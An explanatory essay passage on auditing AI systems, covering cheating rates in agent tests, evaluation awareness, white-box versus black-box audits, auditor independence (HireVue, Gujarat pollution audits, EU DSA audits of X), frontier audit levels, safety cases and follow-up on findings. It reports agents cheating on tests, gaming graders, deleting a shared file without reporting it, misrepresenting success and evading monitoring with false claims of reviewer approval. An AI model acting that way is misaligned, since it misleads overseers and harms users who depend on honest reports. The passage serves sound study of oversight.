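This is a strong objection to calling a model "safe" because it passed a set of general tests. It has less force against tests that find a problem. A model that gives working instructions for a biological weapon is dangerous in almost any product the public can reach, and no hazard analysis of a particular product is needed to conclude that. Khlaaf's argument implies that a buyer should ask for tests of the finished tool on the task it will do.

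### Measuring how often models cheat

Tests can reveal large differences between models that a report on their makers' management would not show. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The published rate for each of 20 models is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

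OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A buyer could not have learned from an audit of Google's management that one of its models cheated almost eight times as often as another. Small differences between models are less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair.

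Cheating can also spoil a test meant to measure something else. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, examines the institute's own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden code. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, such as searching the internet for the answer. Every model that AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

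A model that cheats successfully on a test looks more capable than it is. The institute's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing results, and they know of no successful cheating in the results they have reported. Asking models whether they cheated can't replace this reading, because models did not reliably admit it. A buyer who receives a capability score should ask whether anyone read the transcripts.

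Test results can also mislead if a model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use well above chance. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents now reason explicitly about fooling the grader. A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but testers then have less reason to assume that it will behave the same way in use. Developers may also have trained the model to behave well on the test itself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that the companies report.

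Measuring behaviour in real use is one way to avoid both problems. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. In about 2% of them an agent severely misrepresented its success, and in about 2% an agent evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved its work. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, so the rates may differ elsewhere. Measuring real use also finds harm only after people have started to rely on the system.

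### How much access testers need

Testers can also look inside the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers with black-box access will find only the failures their inputs trigger, and often cannot explain them. With white-box access, which includes a model's internal numerical values, testers can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. They can also search the model's internal activity for knowledge that its answers do not reveal, or train a copy further to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. The paper also recommends that auditors see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, much of which a process auditor would ask for too.

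Later experiments partly support them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, failed. However, the experiment involved only one model and one team without that access. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to keep secrets, but found that a black-box technique, writing the start of the model's answer for it, often worked better than examining the model's internals.

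How much access a tester needs depends on what they want to show. Buolamwini and Gebru could prove that a fault existed by sending photographs to a public service. A tester who wants to rule out a fault that a model may conceal has a much stronger case for deeper access.

Developers object that deeper access could expose their models to theft and their methods to competitors. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Casper and his colleagues answer that auditors could run their tools on the developer's servers without downloading the model, or work on its premises under confidentiality agreements.

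Anthropic has since moved in that direction by giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to its employees'. METR will publish its conclusions, but outside readers will have to trust some evidence that they can't check.

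## Judging the auditor, combining the evidence and following up

A reader who cannot check the evidence behind an audit has to judge the auditor instead. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu warn that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance and so amounts to audit-washing. They argue that before relying on an audit, people need to know who did it, what access the auditor had, what the audit covered, why it was done (for example, to check a narrow legal rule or a broader ethical commitment) and which standards it used.

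HireVue, which sells software for interviewing and assessing job applicants, hired the consulting firm ORCAA to audit it. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA read HireVue's documents on one assessment, concluded that the assessment met the legal standard for non-discrimination, and talked to staff and outsiders about possible improvements. It did not analyse HireVue's data, test its models or look at the kinds of model most likely to show bias. Brookings says HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. The audit may have helped HireVue improve its tools, but a customer who saw only the press release could not have known how little ORCAA had examined.

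Researchers at Northeastern University gave Pymetrics, another hiring vendor, a more thorough audit. They had its source code and data, examined seven models, received their funding before delivering any results, and kept the right to publish. Brookings suggests that academics with other income can be stricter than a firm that depends on audit fees, though two audits are little evidence for that. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, are less impressed with the audit because the company helped to frame the questions.

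ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* goes further and dismisses today's fairness audits as "legitimation theater". That is too sweeping, because the companies named in *Gender Shades* cut their error rates substantially afterwards. However, those companies had not chosen or paid the researchers.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Raji and colleagues compared audits in fields from finance to food safety. They conclude that a third-party audit may be no better than a self-assessment if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little after the audit.

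Raji and colleagues want the law or professional rules to protect auditors' access, because companies have used legal threats and terms of service to stop outsiders from collecting data. Access need not expose trade secrets. NIST, for example, tests face-recognition software through an interface that protects the companies' models. Raji and colleagues also want a professional body to accredit auditors, including academics, journalists and public interest groups. An oversight board would set standards, discipline auditors and decide whether they may sell other services to the companies they audit. It would be modelled on the board the US created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. They also suggest a national system for reporting incidents, like the one for drugs and medical devices, to help auditors decide what to investigate.

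The evidence they collected supports some of this better than the rest. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before, and better-trained teams found more violations. But studies of requiring companies to change auditors regularly have mixed results, since a new auditor has to learn the business. Complaints can also mislead. Residents of poorer neighbourhoods report fewer problems with their streets, so a system that relied on reports could miss the people with the most problems.

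The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons of the year and reports to the regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

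The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants into a reformed system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

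Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%, and average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform did not succeed merely by attracting more honest auditors.

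Raji and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence about payment, but it changed four things at once, and Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects. Plants also had reason to fear an honest report, since about a tenth of them had lost their water or electricity as a penalty in the year before the study. A second team can repeat a pollution reading within days, and a regulator could similarly have another firm rerun a fifth of bias tests. An auditor's judgement that a company manages its risks well would be much harder to repeat.

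### The EU's audits of large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), audited companies choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that Gujarat's experiment removed. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an audit every year. The audits cover the companies' legal duties, including those on recommendation algorithms and advertising.

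The act does set some conditions. FTI Consulting attested in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) that its fee did not depend on the result and that its team had not worked for X, formerly Twitter, in the previous year. The audits must also give reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use. But FTI interpreted this as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits. That is looser than the accountants' definition. X's next auditor, the accounting firm BDO, followed the accountants' standard ISAE 3000, but its *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) left X to interpret the requirements and develop benchmarks where necessary.

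In the first round, in 2024, auditors reached at least one negative conclusion about each of the 19 platforms except Wikipedia, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second, 19 of the 21 published reports had a negative overall opinion. One failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so the opinions on each duty are more useful. KPMG (2026), which audits some of the platforms, calculates that positive opinions on duties rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, which it calls a steady improvement. However, its shares of positive, qualified and negative opinions total 100% in both rounds, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion.

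Those gaps matter most for the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) found that auditors in the first round mostly checked whether a platform had documented a procedure, and had no settled benchmark for judging whether the platform had dealt with the risks. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised its members to withhold an opinion in many cases where the European Commission was already investigating. Four platforms received no opinion on these duties for that reason.

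FTI ignored the advice and was the only auditor to give negative opinions on them. It wrote that it had "not seen evidence" of robust and effective risk assessments at X. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) presents this passage as an example for other auditors. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the next round. BDO gave no opinion on ten provisions under investigation, saying it had not seen the Commission's evidence or criteria. It said its overall opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

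X may have had other reasons for the change, and Albert notes that some EU audit rules require companies to rotate auditors. But if a company can replace a critical auditor with a firm it expects to stay silent, it has the power that random assignment took away from the plants in Gujarat.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching three duties. PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* matches these duties to the articles of the act. All three were within the scope of both FTI's and BDO's audits.

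| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving users through design (Article 25(1)) | Too few controls against deceptive design | No opinion | Breach: the paid blue checkmark deceives users |
| Public repository of advertisements (Article 39) | Mostly complies, but searching may be impractical | No opinion | Breach: not transparent enough and unreliable to access |
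| Researchers' access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Summary covers only requests through a regulator | No opinion | Breach |

FTI was partly right about deceptive design, but its summary of that duty criticised X's procedures and did not mention the checkmark. The Commission examined the checkmark itself and objected that X had moved away from confirming people's identities before giving them "verified" status, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. FTI reported that X published the required information in its advertising repository, and it treated the poor search function as something to improve. The Commission found that researchers could not use the repository to examine potential threats effectively, as Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. FTI's summary would have misled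 a reader who trusted it about the repository, and BDO's report would not have helped with any of the three duties.

Readers who rely on such a report may also have no claim against its author. BDO, for example, accepts no responsibility to anyone but X, as far as the law allows.

### Auditing frontier developers

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have outside audits from 2028. Most outsiders who now see a developer's confidential information do so under private contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that others rarely see the terms of these contracts and that developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

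They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how far the auditor has to take the company's word:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditors mainly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- **Level 2** gives them more confidential information, and they consider the risks of the company as a whole.
- **Level 3** requires them to take still less for granted as they examine the company's systems and procedures.
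- **Level 4** lets them rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. So even a good audit today cannot rule out deliberate fraud like that of the breast-implant maker PIP.

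They want auditors to examine the organisation and its systems together, because risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and management, and a model can do harm before its developer releases it. In the case of Anthropic's 2026 intrusions, for example, it would have taken an inspection of the network to reveal the open internet connection and a test of the model to reveal how recklessly it would use that connection. They also want every audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have experience of auditing but also an interest in its growth.

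The White House accord of September 2026 is much less demanding. It calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but does not define independence, so it may allow a firm that the developer chose, paid and could dismiss. California has opted for a registry of AI auditors, but a buyer would not learn from a listing alone who paid for a particular audit. Farley and Lansang (2025) make the legal case for going further, with mandatory audits by professionals who follow established standards under government oversight.

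Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic cannot veto the reports of METR's six embedded staff, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are far better than HireVue's non-disclosure agreement. Still, each developer picked its own evaluators, and an evaluator that hopes to keep its access has some reason to soften its criticism.

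### Joining the evidence in a safety case

An independent auditor still has to decide what the certificates, records and test results show together. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They begin with a claim about that use, as Khlaaf would insist, break it into smaller claims, and give the evidence for each.

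For the CV-screening supplier, the main claim might be that one buyer can safely use the current version of the tool for a year to shortlist applicants for its customer-service jobs. It would depend on at least four others:

1. **The tool finds suitable people.** The supplier would need to compare its scores with people's later performance in similar jobs. Neither the certificate nor the bias report covers this.
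2. **It treats women and men alike.** The bias report supports this for past applications, and the buyer should repeat the test on its own applicants.
3. **The buyer is using the version that the tester examined.** This takes process evidence, such as release records and a contractual promise to give notice before the language model changes. The certificate helps only a little, because the auditors may never have sampled this tool's records.
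4. **Someone will notice and correct a fault.** Monitoring logs and complaint records are relevant here, but the buyer could also test the process by submitting a batch of altered CVs and timing the supplier's response.

The test result in claim 2 and the records in claim 3 are of little use separately. The supplier might have replaced the model since the test, and a tool that the records show was carefully preserved could still be biased. Writing the argument out also shows the buyer that there is no evidence for the most basic claim, that the tool works.

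The buyer's confidence that all four claims are true is lower than its confidence in each one. If it were 95% sure of each claim, its confidence that all four were true could be as low as 80%.

A common objection is that people who write safety cases start with the conclusion and look for evidence to support it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long warned of this. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

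Defenders of safety cases reply that a company selling a product has already chosen its conclusion, whether or not it writes the argument down, and that a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge. This is fair if a critic with enough access does challenge them. The buyer could ask a reviewer not chosen by the supplier to write the case against the tool. The two companies could also agree before testing which results would end the tool's use, such as an impact ratio below 0.8 among the buyer's own applicants.

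### What happens after a finding

Even a sound finding protects nobody if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper et al., Belfer Center, November 2026) looked for companies' responses to the findings in 449 evaluation reports on frontier AI, written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 179 met the paper's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response from the company on the public record.

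To count as having responded, a company had to publicly document a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly link it to the finding. A company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluators, would count as not having responded. The share of findings that companies ignored may therefore be much lower than 86%, but outsiders cannot tell how much lower. Governments did not make up for the lack of company responses. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

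Other regimes set a deadline for responding to a finding. When the US oversight board finds defects in an audit firm's work, it keeps them out of its public report if the firm corrects them within 12 months, as Raji and colleagues explain. The Commission gave X 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to submit an action plan for the other two breaches, according to PPC Land. X had been free to reject FTI's recommendations as long as it gave its reasons.

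A buyer can write into its contract with a supplier a deadline and the right to have the original tester repeat any test that the tool failed. The repeat is worth paying for. Facebook said it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements, but Raji and colleagues note that outsiders learned only through repeated audits that it had not stopped.
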